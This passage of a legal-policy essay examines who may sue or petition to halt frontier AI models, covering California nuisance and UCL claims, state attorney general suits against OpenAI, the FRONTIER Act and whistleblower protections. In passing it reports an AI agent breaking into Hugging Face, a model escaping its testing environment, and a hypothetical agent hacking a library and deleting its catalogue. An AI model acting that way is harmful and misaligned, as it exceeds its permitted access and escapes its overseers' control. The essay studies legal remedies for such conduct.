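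The companies' better argument is that California's rule rests partly on federal law that no longer exists. The ballot text for Proposition 64 declared that plaintiffs should meet the federal constitutional standard for injury, and Evans looked to federal decisions on diverted resources when she interpreted the measure. The US Supreme Court has since taken a much narrower view of those decisions.

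That argument shouldn't work in the trial court, because a San Francisco judge has to follow the California Supreme Court. The justices could reconsider their decision, but they were interpreting a California statute and are free to keep a looser rule than the federal one. They might keep it, since all seven agreed. An early appeal would take a long time, and by then the companies could have released several more generations of models.

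### Nuisance without special injury

Under California's Civil Code, a private person can sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to them. Everyone shares the risk of an AI catastrophe, so no individual has a special injury from it. Greenpeace and the climate claimants had the same difficulty in the EU courts.

The environmental groups suing Exxon avoided this obstacle by also alleging a private nuisance, meaning an interference with their own property. Someone whose computers an AI agent had broken into could do the same. Hugging Face would be the obvious plaintiff, but it seems very unlikely to want a freeze because its business is sharing AI models.

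The UCL may offer a way around the special-injury rule. California courts have long let plaintiffs base UCL claims on laws they couldn't enforce directly. In 1998, the state Supreme Court let a private company sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for allegedly selling cigarettes to children, although the ban on those sales was a criminal law. Maintaining a public nuisance is also a crime in California, and the criminal provision has no special-injury rule. The companies will argue that allowing such a claim would make the Civil Code's limit pointless. That objection is reasonable, and a judge could go either way.

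### Should a judge make this decision?

California judges can decline to hear a claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) if deciding it would mean setting complex economic policy or doing a regulator's job. In 2007 an appeals court declined to decide a dispute over nursing home staffing levels for this reason. Deciding how capable AI systems may become seems to be a much bigger policy question than nursing home staffing.

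The companies can also point out that a court-ordered freeze would be stricter than a bill California's governor has already rejected. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

The nonprofits can reply that a veto isn't a law. The California Supreme Court has said that plaintiffs can't use the UCL against conduct that the legislature has specifically permitted, but that failing to ban something is different from permitting it. SB 53 doesn't give anyone permission to build a dangerous model. Judges also often apply nuisance law to new technologies without new legislation.

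I expect the companies to make the most progress with this defence, because a judge who accepted it could end the case without ruling on whether AI is dangerous.

 A judge who granted the freeze would be taking responsibility for a large part of the economy, with no agency to help.

Even a judge who took the case might not order a halt. Hetzscholdt, a commentator who finds the evidence of safety problems persuasive, argues in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026) that the nonprofits treat incomplete understanding of a system as an inability to control it. Regulators allow drugs and aircraft that nobody can predict perfectly, as long as somebody manages the risks. A judge who agreed could order better containment during tests and still let the companies build stronger models.

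If the nonprofits did win a freeze, though, it would probably take effect at once. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an order to do something, but not an order to refrain from doing something. The companies would have to persuade a court to pause the freeze while they appealed.

### Free speech and federal law

The companies may also argue that writing and publishing software is speech, so an order against developing a model would violate the First Amendment. xAI is already making a free-speech argument against a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. It lost its request for a preliminary injunction and appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to S.T.O.P. (2026), a privacy group that supports the law. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology filed a brief supporting California. Its lawyer Tyler Whitmer is also representing the nonprofits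 in San Francisco.

A duty to disclose some facts is much easier to defend than a ban on building a product. The nonprofits would say that a freeze concerns what a system can do, not the ideas it expresses. That distinction seems right for an agent that hacks computers, but less convincing for a chatbot that is simply better at explaining things.

California also has an "anti-SLAPP" law, which lets defendants ask a judge to strike out lawsuits that target speech on public issues. Exxon's attempt to use it failed because the law exempts cases brought in the public interest. The AI nonprofits should fit this exemption more easily than the plaintiffs suing Exxon did, because they want only an injunction, while those plaintiffs also sought compensation. A defendant who loses because of the exemption can't appeal until later in the case, which saves the plaintiffs a long delay.

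Federal law doesn't yet give the companies an obvious defense. Congress has not passed a general law that stops states from regulating AI, and an executive order alone can't override state law. The companies could still argue that a freeze would interfere with national security, since the military uses some of their models. The Justice Department might well support them, as it supported xAI when the NAACP sued over the company's gas turbines.

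### Why moving to federal court may not help

Defendants often try to move a state case to federal court, which they can do only if the federal court could have heard it originally. Exxon moved the environmental groups' case, and it stayed in federal court. Exxon also moved a related case by California's attorney general, but the federal court sent it back to state court, and Exxon appealed.

The AI companies would find it harder than Exxon did to move a case to federal court. A defendant normally can't do so on the ground that the parties come from different states if any defendant is from the state where the plaintiffs sued. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California, while Exxon's is in Texas.

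If the companies found another ground for moving the case to federal court, they would have to show that the court has jurisdiction. They would therefore have to argue that the nonprofits have an injury that gives them federal standing, though they would much rather argue the opposite. If they proved that the nonprofits lack federal standing, the federal judge would have to send the case back to San Francisco instead of dismissing it, under a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision.

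No defendant had responded in court by November 13, the day after the filing, and no judge had ruled on any of this.

### Attorneys general

A state attorney general can avoid most arguments over standing. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state's attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys sue without having lost anything, and they can seek civil penalties as well as an order to stop the practice. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued under the law against the operators of websites that made fake nude images of real people, and several of the sites later shut down or blocked Californians.

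Other states have similar laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in a state court in Highlands County on June 1, 2026, mainly under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The Act doesn't require his office to show an injury to the state. As the Act requires, the office told the court that it had investigated and decided that suing served the public interest. It is also trying to hold Altman personally liable.

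Florida sued OpenAI only under state law and expressly disclaimed any federal claim, according to OpenClassActions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* (2026). This gives OpenAI less opportunity to argue that the case belongs in federal court.

Uthmeier's original claims were about ChatGPT's users and outputs. He accused OpenAI of misrepresenting the product's safety, and said that ChatGPT had given information to school shooters, offered guidance on self-harm and addicted young people.

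Florida went further in September, when it filed a motion for an order that would stop OpenAI's work on new models unless somebody outside the company oversaw it. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

After Florida filed the motion, OpenAI said that it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had additional safeguards. The open letter of 2023 had not led to a pause. It's hard to say how much Florida contributed to this one, because OpenAI faced pressure from several sources after the Hugging Face break-in. The pause was voluntary and applied to one company, and OpenAI would decide when the new safeguards were good enough.

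OpenAI could use the pause to argue that Florida no longer needs a court order. Judges are usually wary of that argument, because a defendant who stops voluntarily can start again once the case ends. When a public body sues to enforce a law, Florida's courts generally presume that breaking it causes irreparable harm, which a private plaintiff would have to prove.

Florida will have more trouble connecting the order to the violation. If ChatGPT gave a teenager dangerous advice, a judge can easily order OpenAI to change ChatGPT. It's less clear why the order should also cover a model that doesn't exist yet and that OpenAI might never offer to teenagers. OpenAI will also object that a judge in one Florida county shouldn't control research in other states. A court in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, would have less difficulty with that objection.

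OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company wanted to work with states on rules for "the entire AI industry – not just one company". This is self-serving but fair, because if Florida won, OpenAI would have to wait for an outside reviewer and its competitors would not. The San Francisco nonprofits avoided this problem, at least among the biggest American developers, by suing five companies.

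### The eight states

In October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI in courts around the country. They allege that ChatGPT has coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or other people. They want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving AI models unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

| Suit | Must the plaintiff have lost something? | What OpenAI could not do | What would let it continue |
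|---|---|---|---|
| Four nonprofits | Yes, money or property | Develop or deploy anything more capable than its best system on November 12 | Nothing, unless the judge lifts the order |
| Florida | No | Develop new models without outside oversight | Accepting outside oversight |
| Eight states | No | Develop self-improving models that it can't align | Ensuring that the models are aligned |

Florida's condition is the easiest to meet. OpenAI has already promised the White House it will hire outside auditors by the end of December, and it could propose the same auditors to the judge in Florida.

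The eight states' condition could be the strictest or the weakest of the three, depending on how it is read. A literal reading would make the order a ban, because nobody currently knows how to guarantee that a self-improving model shares human values, and people disagree about what those values are. But if a court read it loosely, OpenAI could continue after running some tests and declaring itself satisfied. A judge might refuse to sign an order this vague, since an appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD for vagueness.

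Separate suits in eight states give the attorneys general more chances to find a sympathetic judge and could leave OpenAI with conflicting orders. A company sued by that many governments often negotiates one settlement with all of them, and the settlement's terms would probably matter more than any single ruling.

For an ordinary opponent of AI, the main weakness of relying on a state attorney general is that nobody can force one to sue, although voters in 43 states can remove theirs at the next election. If the attorney general settles on terms that leave the models on sale, people who wanted a ban usually can't reopen the case.

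### Enforcing the frontier AI laws

California and New York have both passed laws specifically about frontier models, and both leave enforcement to the state.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. The law gives no official the power to block a release. A developer that followed its published framework would not violate SB 53 by releasing a model that many people thought was dangerous.

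New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents of critical harm to the state within 72 hours of discovering them, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but members of the public can't sue under the act.

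The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This would have given the attorney general a direct legal basis for stopping a release. Before signing the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's.

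These laws may still help private challengers indirectly. Challengers can use the documents that developers have to publish as evidence, particularly if a company hasn't done what it promised. In California, a nonprofit with standing under the UCL might also be able to base a claim on a violation of SB 53. The statute reserves civil penalties for the attorney general, but the nonprofit could seek an injunction to stop a company from releasing a model until the company had followed its own framework. Companies would answer that the legislature meant to bar private lawsuits altogether. No court has decided the point, but this claim looks more winnable than one for a general freeze, because the judge would be holding a company to its own published rules.

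### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware have used their power over charities, without suing, to come closer than any other officials to an ongoing mechanism for stopping an OpenAI release.

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit parent controlled the business. When the company wanted to restructure to raise money more easily, it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it operates. Both have a duty to protect charitable assets. In September 2025, Public Citizen (2025) asked them to reject a plan that would give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company.

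They let the restructuring go ahead the next month, with conditions. The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the for-profit company's directors. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The nonprofit's safety committee can order changes to a model and halt its release.

On paper, the committee has real power to block a frontier model before its release. But its members are OpenAI directors, and outsiders have no right to petition it or see its reasons. If it ignored an obvious danger, the attorneys general could enforce the agreement, and Public Citizen could write to them again.

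The approach would be hard to repeat with other AI companies. The attorneys general had leverage because a charity controlled OpenAI, and OpenAI needed their cooperation at a particular moment. Google and Meta have always been for-profit companies, so there is no charity for an attorney general to protect.

### Users who object to a slowdown

People who would be worse off if the nonprofits won can also sue. AI users in Florida and California have accused Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. The users say the companies made the agreement publicly. All four companies are also defendants in the nonprofits' suit, where the nonprofits accuse them of developing AI too fast.

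Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they offer customers, and a good motive doesn't necessarily excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a case in which a society of professional engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that competitors can't defend an agreement like that by arguing that competition itself is unsafe. If the users can prove that the AI companies agreed to hold back their models, the companies will have to explain why their case is different.

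Several executives have said publicly that they would like the industry to slow down, and saying so isn't an agreement. Companies can also lobby the government together for stricter rules without breaking antitrust law. Shared safety standards are often lawful if they leave each company free to compete.

The users' standing looks fairly strong, because they can claim that the alleged pact made the product they pay for worse. They use that product now, whereas the nonprofits are suing over a disaster that may never happen. The users will still have trouble showing how good the models would have been without the pact.

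This suit could make it harder for companies to pause voluntarily. A developer that thinks its next model is dangerous can lawfully delay it alone, but it will fall behind. If it asks its competitors to wait as well, it takes a legal risk. A court order or law that covered the whole industry would remove that risk, because each company could comply without making an agreement with the others. The nonprofits' freeze would remove it for five companies. A private settlement in which the same five promised each other to stop would be much easier for the users to challenge.

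## Who should be entitled to start a challenge

California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general sue an AI developer without having lost anything, but a private person who opposes AI can sue under it only if they have lost money or property because of the company's conduct. Legislators could choose a different rule, and their choice matters because the people who know most about a model, the people it has hurt and the people who want it withdrawn are rarely the same.

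### Six objectors to one break-in

Suppose an AI agent working on a task for someone else breaks into a university library's server, copies the borrowing records and deletes part of the catalogue. The agent runs on a frontier model that a Californian developer sells in the United States and the EU.

Six parties object. The library has to rebuild its catalogue. A parent, who has never used the model and has no records on the server, fears that a hospital will be next. A firm that built a research assistant on the same model wants to know whether its own product could do this. A safety nonprofit wants the model withdrawn. A worker at the developer has seen the agent do something similar in testing. A foreign government worries about its own computers.

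For the European routes, suppose that the break-in happened in Spain and that the foreign government is outside the EU.

| Route | Who can start it | Who must answer | What can be ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal lawsuit | The library; the firm or foreign government over losses of its own; the nonprofit through a member at real risk | The developer | Damages, or an injunction if another break-in is likely |
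| Recall petition | Nobody usefully, because the agent is not a vehicle and probably not a consumer "article" | Nobody | Nothing |
| FTC complaint | All six | Nobody | If the FTC acts, an end to the unfair practice, perhaps including deletion of the model |
| Drug-style withdrawal petition | Nobody, because no agency approved the model | Nobody | Nothing |
| Environmental challenge | Nobody, because the release involved no federal action | Nobody | Nothing |
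| Licence hearing | Nobody, because there is no licence | Nobody | Nothing |
| Export-control order | Only the Commerce Department, though all six can write to it | The developer, if Commerce acts | A ban on foreign access, which can shut the model down for everyone |
| EU AI Act complaint about the agent | All six, though a foreign government would be an unusual complainant | The AI Office, with a reference number | Removal of the agent from the EU market |
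| EU AI Act complaint about the model | The firm; arguably the nonprofit, if it builds something on the model | The AI Office, which must hear the complainant before closing any proceedings | Restriction, withdrawal or recall in the EU, and fines |
| EU whistleblower tool | The worker | The AI Office, with progress updates | The same |
| EU qualified alert | Only the scientific panel | The AI Office, within two weeks | The same |
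| EU collective action | The nonprofit, if a member state has approved it to sue for consumers | The developer | An order to stop breaking the law, or compensation |
| GDPR complaint | Borrowers whose records the agent copied; the nonprofit, if a borrower asks it to | The privacy regulator, within three months | A ban on using the data, or its deletion |
| California state court | The library; the nonprofit, if it spent money responding; the firm, if it lost money | The developer | An injunction |
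| State attorney general's lawsuit | Only the attorney general, though all six can write to the office | The developer, if the state sues | An injunction and civil penalties |

The library has the strongest case in an American court, but mostly for damages. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that a man whom Los Angeles police had choked during a traffic stop couldn't get an injunction against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that the police were likely to choke him again. A library that an agent has hacked once would have a similar problem showing that it was likely to be hacked again. It might also not know whom to sue. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face reported the July break-in to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

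The parent can write to the FTC, the Commerce Department and her attorney general, but none of them has to reply. A parent in Spain who complains gets a reference number. The firm can complain about the model itself in Europe, but it would lose its own product if the complaint led to the model's withdrawal. That leaves the nonprofit, which wants the model withdrawn and could ask a California judge to order it. The nonprofit would have standing because its staff had spent time on the problem, a reason that has little to do with whether the model is dangerous.

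### Ordinary people, victims and organisations

The simplest rule would let any person start a challenge. It would include everyone who bears the risk and avoid year-long disputes about standing. The best objection is that a regulator might receive thousands of petitions and struggle to find the few with real evidence, since an AI model can write a plausible petition in minutes.

Lawmakers could let only users start a challenge, since users know the product and have a contract with the developer. But this would exclude the library, which was harmed by the agent without ever using it. It also wouldn't keep many people out, since anyone can become a user by opening an account.

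A rule that requires an injury gives the decision-maker something to examine, such as the library's server logs. It can cover small losses if victims sue together. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of AI in US federal court opinions, found 37 class actions and concluded that they bring claims that would otherwise fail on procedural or economic grounds. However, an injury rule does nothing about a catastrophe until it has happened.

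Downstream firms use a model every day, so their complaints about its faults are likely to be accurate. But they also depend on the model, which makes them poorly placed to ask for its withdrawal.

Recognised organisations can hire experts and combine many people's concerns, and they risk their reputation if they file baseless challenges. Pi and colleagues found that public-interest groups sometimes act for whole populations when a harm is diffuse or hard to attribute to one person, which is true of most risks from frontier models. But it is hard to decide which organisations to recognise, and a government could refuse to recognise its critics. Nonprofits are also unelected, so people might reasonably wonder whether a nonprofit speaks for them or for its donors.

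### Experts, insiders and governments

An expert panel can tell a real danger from a frightening demonstration, and it can act before anyone is hurt. But people outside the panel usually can't make it look at their evidence. Many of the best-qualified experts also have ties to AI companies, and excluding them all would make the panel less knowledgeable.

Company insiders often know about a problem before anyone else. Some have changed their employer's plans despite having no legal right to challenge them. Pi and colleagues cite the protests by Google employees that ended the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

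An insider may have seen only part of the evidence, though, or may have a grudge, so a worker's accusation needs checking. Because most insiders also have a financial reason to stay quiet, particularly those who own shares that would lose value if the model were withdrawn, a lack of complaints from staff is weak evidence that the model is safe.

One argument for letting state attorneys general start challenges is that they have investigators and lawyers and answer to voters. The best objection is that voters reward some cases more than others. A case about a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself is much clearer to voters than one about a weak biosecurity test, even if the test matters more. A judge in one state could also end up setting the rules for the whole country.

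Other countries have a good moral claim to start a challenge, because a pathogen made with an AI system's help could spread to them and their citizens can't vote for the officials who regulate the developer. Legal precedent gives them less support. Mexico sued American gun makers over violence committed with their guns, and in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. In 1941 an international tribunal held Canada responsible for smoke from a smelter in British Columbia that had damaged farms in Washington state, but it could hear the case only because Canada had agreed to arbitration.

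A foreign government with a right to challenge might also use it to slow down a competitor. China would gain from delays at American labs whether or not their models were dangerous, and the United States would likewise gain from delays at Chinese labs.

Enforcement across borders is also hard. Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, has not complied with fines under the GDPR, and Pi and colleagues note that it has no establishment or assets in the EU.

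### The case for wide access

The most common argument for wide access is that if challengers must show a special injury, nobody can object to a danger that everyone shares. Judges usually answer that voters can deal with shared problems through politics, but that depends on legislators acting. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

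Existing legislation doesn't fill the gap either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and foreign rules for frontier AI and finds four recurring measures: safety frameworks, transparency, risk assessment and risk mitigation. All four are duties for developers, and none gives outsiders a right to object.

Legislators may be slow to act because they disagree about how dangerous AI is, so delay doesn't prove that politics has failed. But disagreement is a weaker excuse when a bill never gets a vote.

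Supporters of wide access also point out that non-users bear risks they never accepted, without getting the service that users of an AI agent get in return. One reply is that non-users benefit too, for example from cheaper software and medical research, and that people impose risks on each other all the time. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and society mostly deals with this through licences, insurance and compensation, without giving each pedestrian a veto over cars.

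I find the comparison with driving persuasive for the deleted catalogue, because the developer can pay to rebuild it.

Relying on compensation after the harm fails for a disaster that would cost more than the developer owns, because the victims could not collect all they were owed. The case for letting non-users object in advance is therefore strongest for the largest risks.

Regulators may also have too few staff, or be too close to the industry, to act on their own. When Mississippi's regulator exempted xAI's gas turbines from permits, the Clean Air Act let the NAACP sue anyway. Short staffing is a better argument for a right to sue than for a right to petition, because a plaintiff brings its own lawyers and experts, while a petition gives the same few officials more work.

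### The case for narrow access

Companies can misuse a broad right to challenge to hold back their competitors. Brand-name drug makers have used petitions to delay cheaper generics, and an AI developer could similarly gain billions if a competitor's model were delayed by a few months. Lawmakers could discourage this by requiring petitioners to disclose who funds them and by barring competitors from requesting an interim suspension. Competitors could still submit evidence, which might be useful, as Amazon's findings about Fable 5 showed.

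Opponents of wide access also say that courts lack the expertise to judge a frontier model. They have a point, since a judge has no good way to choose between two experts' guesses about the probability of a catastrophe. But this is mainly an argument for sending technical questions to an agency first. Courts already review agency decisions about drugs and reactors without deciding for themselves whether the drug or reactor is safe.

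People who rely on a model can lose a great deal if it is withdrawn. Legion LegalTech said it faced an existential threat after Fable 5 went offline, and a blind person who uses a model to describe their surroundings could lose some independence. These users are easy to overlook because a dispute about a withdrawal normally involves only the challenger, the developer and the government. They should probably be able to take part in any case that could end the service.

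Concern about delay already influences other areas of law. On December 1, 2026, the House passed a bill to speed up permits for energy projects. The chairman of the responsible committee said it would limit "frivolous litigation" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *House Passes Permitting Reforms to Lower Costs and Unleash American Energy*, 2026).

The best argument for narrow access is that elected bodies should decide how much risk to accept in return for medical advances or faster economic growth. People disagree about this, and a judge's opinion is worth no more than a voter's. But a legislature can choose to give people a right to challenge a model, as Congress did when it let people sue polluters under the Clean Air Act. The argument is therefore only a reason for judges not to create access that lawmakers withheld.

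Separating the right to be heard from the power to stop a model removes much of the disagreement. The experts Schmude and colleagues interviewed similarly distinguished judicial from non-judicial ways of contesting AI. A regulator could accept evidence from anyone at little risk to the model's users. It could be required to give a reasoned answer to a smaller group, including victims, downstream firms, insiders and recognised organisations. Only the regulator or a court would be able to suspend the model.

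### How much evidence, and how fast an answer

A challenger should need much less evidence to start an inquiry than to halt a model. As a rough test, a temporary suspension makes sense when *p* > *C*/*B*, where *p* is the probability that the allegation is true, *C* is the harm the suspension would cause, and *B* is the harm it would prevent if the model is dangerous.

The hypothetical model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to the deaths of 1% of Americans, or 3,400 expected deaths a year. Suspending it for 45 days would prevent about 420 of them. At $13 million per life, close to the figure US transport regulators use, *B* is about $5.5 billion.

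- If the suspension costs developers and users $1 billion, the allegation needs to be at least 18% likely to be true.
- If the regulator only stops the model from acting on outside computers, at a cost of $100 million, 2% is enough.
- If nine in ten attackers would switch to a competitor's model, *B* falls to $550 million. The full suspension is then never worthwhile, and the partial one needs an 18% chance.

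All the figures about the model are invented, and nobody could calculate *p* precisely. The comparison still shows why a regulator should be able to restrict one dangerous feature on weaker evidence than it would need to withdraw the whole model.

A deadline for answering a challenge needs a consequence if the regulator misses it. Otherwise the regulator will often be late, as NHTSA is with recall petitions. Lawmakers can decide who benefits from the delay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a proposed framework that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluate models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and developers could go ahead if it didn't finish in time. The paper notes that the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing.

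Lawmakers could treat an agency's failure to answer a petition as a refusal and let the petitioner go to court, where a judge would review the refusal as judges already review the FDA's denials of petitions. Under *Heckler v. Chaney*, US courts presume that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so a US statute would have to provide for this review clearly.

### Suspension, proof and costs

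The most detailed American plan for suspending a model is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as its sponsors introduced it in July. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the order could cover the developer's internal use. The steps would be:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
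2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it by making a new finding based on current facts.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington. It can't challenge the provisional order earlier, except on constitutional grounds.

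This is a better process than the one Anthropic got in June, because the Secretary would have to give reasons for the order. But only the developer would have procedural rights. Neither a customer like Legion nor the library nor the nonprofit could ask for a hearing. Someone who thought the Secretary had lifted an order too early would have no formal way to object. The public might not see a provisional order, because the bill requires the Secretary to publish only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order.

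The bill requires the Secretary to show that "adequate evidence" supports a provisional order. For challenges by private parties, the Amsterdam court's approach in the Grok case looks more promising. Offlimits raised reasonable doubt about xAI's safeguards, and xAI then had to show that they worked. Under this approach, the library would produce its server logs and the developer would have to explain what it had changed. This seems fair because the developer has the test results. The developer's burden should cover only the failure in question, though, since no developer can prove that its agent will never misbehave.

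Legal costs could stop most challenges before they begin. In federal court, a plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction normally has to put up money to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges often ask public-interest groups for only a token amount. Otherwise, few nonprofits could afford to halt a frontier model for even a week. Lawmakers could make developers pay the legal fees of successful challengers, and make challengers pay the developer's fees only when they acted in bad faith.

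### Bills that would let people sue

Congress has not given the public a right to have a frontier model suspended, and the leading bills probably wouldn't create one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan among the cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Erin Houchin cited a model's escape from its testing environment that week as a reason to support the bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

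Under the July text, members of the public could report a critical safety incident confidentially. Officials would have to review developers' reports but could ignore everyone else's, as in California. The bill created a private right to sue only against auditors whose wilful misconduct had led to death or serious injury. State attorneys general could sue developers to enforce the reporting and audit rules.

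The bill would also have stopped the federal government from using any other law to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would probably have ruled out another export-control order like the one against Fable 5, if the stated reason was such a risk. The bill would have blocked new state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, but not generally applicable state laws. The San Francisco nonprofits rely on generally applicable laws, so their suit would have had a good chance of surviving.

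*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious federal bills as of December 4. One was the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had revised without Obernolte's formal support. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

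The SAFE AI Act would help the library most, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so the library wouldn't need to be a customer. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let individuals sue over harm from AI products. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that the US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue too. Congress has not passed the bill.

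The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for state legislatures. It would make frontier developers pay for catastrophic harm even if they had been careful. It adds up the deaths and injuries that one developer's models cause across events over 12 months, which partly solves the problem of harm spread across many victims. The threshold is still 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, and a hacked library would fall far below it. Only victims of the catastrophe could sue privately, though a state attorney general could ask for an injunction.

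The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a model causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should be able to award punitive damages that reflect the larger risk. If an AI agent destroyed a library's catalogue and a jury thought it could just as easily have shut down a hospital, the developer might owe the library far more than the cost of a new catalogue. The amount would depend on a guess about a disaster that didn't happen, but the prospect of such damages would give developers a strong reason to withdraw a dangerous model before the next incident, even without a court order.

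Illinois's SB 3444, introduced in February 2026, would instead protect frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophic harms, including events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. OpenAI backed it that spring, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). A developer would lose the protection if it had acted intentionally or recklessly, or had not published safety and transparency reports, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The bill was still in the state Senate when OpenAI announced its support.

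### Whistleblowers and auditors

A worker who reports a dangerous model needs protection from retaliation, and the person receiving the report needs the power to act on it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects the worker but gives the recipient little power. A worker can report a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If the developer retaliates and the worker sues successfully, the court can award attorney's fees. But the attorney general can't use the law to block the model.

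Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections before SB 53 passed, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). This is a serious omission because developers hire outside specialists to test their models, and those specialists may be the first to see a dangerous result.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, before Congress since May 2025, has a similar gap. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, thinks the bill does most of what is needed but could leave out contracted evaluators and employees who report violations of state AI laws. A June 2026 draft of another federal bill, the Great American AI Act, also included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That draft might have overridden the state laws on frontier developers, including California's.

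The July version of the FRONTIER Act had no whistleblower section and relied on licensed auditors instead. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. An auditor that found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who would consider an emergency order.

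An auditor that reported its client might lose the contract, but one that stayed silent could lose its licence if the model turned out to be unsafe. The Secretary wouldn't have to act on a referral, and the auditor couldn't appeal. Unlike outsiders, though, auditors would have access to the developer's records and staff and could report directly to the official who can suspend the model. Under that bill, the worker who had seen the agent misbehave in testing would probably do better to tell the auditor than to file a public report.
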